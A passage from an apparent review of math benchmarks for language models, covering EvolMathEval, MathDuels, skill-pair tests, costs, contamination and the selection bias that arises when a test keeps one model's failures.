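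*EvolMathEval* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method modelled on evolution. It starts with existing problems or builds new ones backwards from the answer, and then changes them. Some changes add equations about unrelated variables, and others add a story or irrelevant text. Another links two problems much as *R-HORIZON* does, but defines a number in the second problem as a multiple of the first problem's answer. A formula then estimates how hard each problem is, and the easiest go through a second round of changes.

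On GSM8K and similar collections, the changes reduced accuracy by an average of 48%. Part of this drop probably comes from unclear problems, since one of the changes deliberately adds "ambiguous, algebraically unsolvable conditions" about the problem's own variables. An automatic check passed 99.3% of 300 problems, but it only confirmed that the original formulas were still in the text. It would not detect an added sentence that gives a careful reader a reason to change the answer, which was the main doubt about GSM-NoOp.

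Wang and colleagues based the weights in their difficulty formula on how well each feature predicted models' errors. They gave the largest weight to the share of text without mathematical terms. They gave a negative weight to a language model's rating of difficulty, because the target models did slightly better on the problems it rated as harder. That correlation was not quite significant, but it is a good reason not to let a language model set the difficulty levels of a test.

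Both methods produce a list of failures without an explanation. A model may fail two questions together because they involve the same skill, or just because both are long. A researcher still has to form a hypothesis and write the controls.

### Contests between models

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has models compete to stump one another. Each of 19 models wrote 30 problems and tried to solve the other models' problems. To write a problem, a model first wrote instructions for itself, then followed them, and finally made the result harder. In a trial with four strong models as writers, solvers failed 5.1% of the problems when the writers wrote them directly and 25.0% when they used all three steps.

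The ranking comes from the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each solver an ability s and each problem a difficulty d, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

A solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability, and an 88% chance if its ability is 2 higher than the difficulty. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. Even with the three steps, 39% of the problems were solved by every solver, so hard problems are difficult for models to write.

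Xu and colleagues expect the contest to stay difficult because stronger models will write harder problems. They report that 27.6% of the problems from the two newest models went unsolved by at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems from the other models. However, they count 275 problems from the two newest models, which should have written only 60 in total (30 each), so it is unclear which problems the comparison covers.

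GPT-5.4 also acted as referee, although it was a contestant itself. Whenever a solver's answer differed from the author's, GPT-5.4 decided whether the problem was valid and which answer was right. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro referee 414 problems again, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a problem in 97.5% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two referees that each rejected 2 or 3% of the problems at random would agree about 95% of the time. The two models' 99.4% agreement on the right answers is more reassuring.

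For this comparison, the main limit of MathDuels is that its formula gives each model one ability score for all of mathematics, so it can't represent a model that is strong in general but fails to borrow across zeros.

### Pairs of skills

Fu and colleagues took their longest list of skills from *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, which tests whether models can use skills together. In that project, Shah and colleagues had language models extract skills from the MATH benchmark and write problems that need two of them, chosen at random. People then checked and revised the problems. A model's solve rate on the resulting set, MATH², was roughly the square of its rate on MATH, so a model that solved 80% of MATH would solve about 64% of MATH².

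As with the pairs of GSM8K questions, independent errors would produce the same drop, so the drop doesn't show that the model has trouble combining skills. A targeted version would take one pair, such as remainders and function composition, test each skill alone at the same difficulty, and then test both together. Its problems would be less varied than those in MATH², but the cause of a drop would be clearer.

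### Cost, contamination and wrong answers

| Kind of test | Explains failures | Covers | Effort for new problems | Source of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Yes, with good controls | One suspected factor | Very low once the code exists | A program |
| Expert-written | Rarely | The experts' fields | High | Experts |
| Failure search | No, but gives clues | Areas where the search finds failures | Low | An existing key or a model |
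| Contest | No | Whatever the models write | Moderate | Authors and a referee model |
| Skill pairs | Partly | Pairs from a list | Moderate | A model, then people |

Using experts costs the most, especially when they also have to grade. For First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, thirty reviewers met for two days to judge five systems' solutions to ten problems. A computer can check Lean proofs, but the attempts are expensive. One model's run on the 68 Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts brought its total to five solved problems and the bill to over $220,000. Contests need no experts, but the number of attempts grows quickly as models are added. With 19 models and 30 problems each, a contest takes 10,260 attempts, and one more model adds 1,140.

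Contamination affects published sets most. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, and some of the research behind them is still being published. Stump and colleagues therefore expect future models to do better "for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematical ability", and they treat the dated scores as their result. Epoch AI plans to leave out any Erdős problem that was solved before a model's training cutoff.

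Keeping some problems hidden from a developer makes it possible to check whether access to the others raised its model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. An advantage from access would have led to a higher score on the 28 problems than on the other 20, but with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

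Answers written by experts can be unreliable. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath problems, including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. The Leipzig organisers removed three questions after an AI review and later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answers GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A generator that computes each answer in two ways avoids most such errors, but only for problems that a program can solve. Targeted tests therefore suit arithmetic and school algebra much better than research mathematics.

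### Why one model's failures make an unfair ranking

Suppose models E and F each solve 80% of a large collection of problems. A researcher gives every problem to E once and keeps the ones it fails. E has scored 0% on that set, while F will solve some of the problems, so F looks better although the two are equally good.

Asking Model E again removes the bad luck, as with the recovery of picked failures, but it doesn't remove all of the bias. Let p and q be the probabilities that E and F solve a particular problem, and let p̄ and q̄ be their averages over the whole collection. A problem enters the set with probability 1 − p, so the set contains more of the problems that E finds hard. On new attempts, the expected solve rates are

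Model E: p̄ − Var(p)/(1 − p̄)

Model F: q̄ − Cov(p, q)/(1 − p̄)

Var(p) measures how much E's chance of success varies from problem to problem. Cov(p, q) measures how much the same problems tend to be hard for both models. Both models do worse on the selected problems, but E's score usually drops more, because the selection fully matches the problems that are hard for E and only partly matches those that are hard for F.

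For example, suppose both averages are 0.8, both chances have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between them is 0.7. Then Var(p) is 0.09 and Cov(p, q) is 0.063. Model E should solve 35% of the selected problems and Model F 48.5%, a gap of 13.5 points between equally good models. Selecting F's failures instead would reverse the order. The bias disappears only if exactly the same problems are hard for both models, or if all problems are equally hard for E.

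In the Leipzig results, luck may explain part of the models' low first scores. The organisers used each model's first attempt both to accept questions and to score the model. Between the first stage and the average of 20 new attempts, GPT-5.5 rose from 44% to 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15% to 20% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. An outside company ran the new attempts, possibly with other settings, so the rise doesn't prove that luck was involved. Selecting questions this way still gives a newer model, which played no part in the selection, a small advantage over these three.

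For Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it. This spreads the disadvantage across the five models but doesn't remove it. Researchers who start from problems that one model solved, as Barker and colleagues did for their numeric remapping, bias the test in that model's favor instead.

Another approach is to search for each model's failures separately. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, had a language model rewrite each problem until the target model failed, up to 15 times. Llama 3 8B failed a rewritten version of 64% of the GSM8K problems it had originally solved, and 88% when the limit was raised to 50 rewrites. If every model gets the same limit, this procedure is fairer than testing them all on problems that one model failed. But the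 models no longer face the same problems, and the score depends heavily on the limit and on how well the rewriter targets each model's weak points.

A targeted test uses new problems, so chance failures in the first results don't affect its score, but the choice of topic still affects comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher tests borrowing in subtraction because Model E kept getting it wrong. The new problems can show that E borrows less reliably than Model F, but not that E is worse at arithmetic overall, because nobody looked as carefully for F's weaknesses. A fair ranking needs topics chosen without looking at either model's results, for instance from a curriculum.

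### Limits of targeted tests

The most serious limit of a targeted test is that it finds only the weakness somebody suspected. A model can pass 20 such tests and still fail at something no one thought of, which a broad benchmark or a search for failures might have caught. But a broad benchmark can also miss a weakness if so few of its problems test for it that failing them barely changes the average score. Searches for failures can also suggest weaknesses to test, so people don't have to think of them all.

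A low solve rate also doesn't show how often the failure matters in use. Suppose borrowing across zeros lowers a model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.03 points in a product where one request in a thousand requires it, and by 6 points in a bookkeeping program where one request in five does. The test measures the 30-point drop, but the researcher has to get the frequency from records of actual use. The advantage of measuring the two separately is that the same test result applies to both products.

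Results from any test go out of date when developers replace or retrain a model, as happened with the letter-counting failures, but this affects fixed problem sets more. When models solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4, Epoch AI needed new problems, whereas a generator can produce longer numbers or deeper chains in seconds. But harder problems are useful only if the hypothesis still holds. If a new model borrows reliably in subtraction at every practical length, it makes sense to record the date and model version and stop testing for that weakness.

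Finally, a developer can train a model on the generator's output. Hou and colleagues trained models on their rewritten problems and made them significantly more robust to rewrites of the same kind. A higher score after such training might mean that the model has learned to borrow in subtraction, or only that it has learned this template. A researcher can check by keeping private a second generator that requires the same skill in another form, such as making change from a large banknote. If only the score on the first generator's problems rises, the training has not fixed the weakness. A published list of questions does not allow this check, and a model can memorise its answers.

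### When to combine methods

Someone who already has a precise suspicion can go straight to a targeted test. Otherwise, it makes sense to start with a failure search on half of the available problems, read the failures, and discard those with faulty questions or answers. The next step is to check whether the suspected factor also lowers the solve rate on the other half. If it does, a generator with matched controls can test whether that factor is the cause.

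When the goal is to choose between models, the main evidence should be a broad set of problems that resemble the intended use, chosen without regard to which ones the candidates fail. Targeted tests can then cover the few skills where an error would be serious, using the same problems for every candidate.

Expert-written problems can also be used after a targeted test to check whether the weakness matters outside the generated problems. Suppose a model's accuracy on generated problems is 20 percentage points lower when they require a long chain of functions. If the model does equally well on experts' problems with and without such chains, the generated problems may contain a difficulty that real ones lack, or there may be too few expert-written problems to show the effect. Calculating how many problems are needed to detect the effect will help to decide between these explanations.
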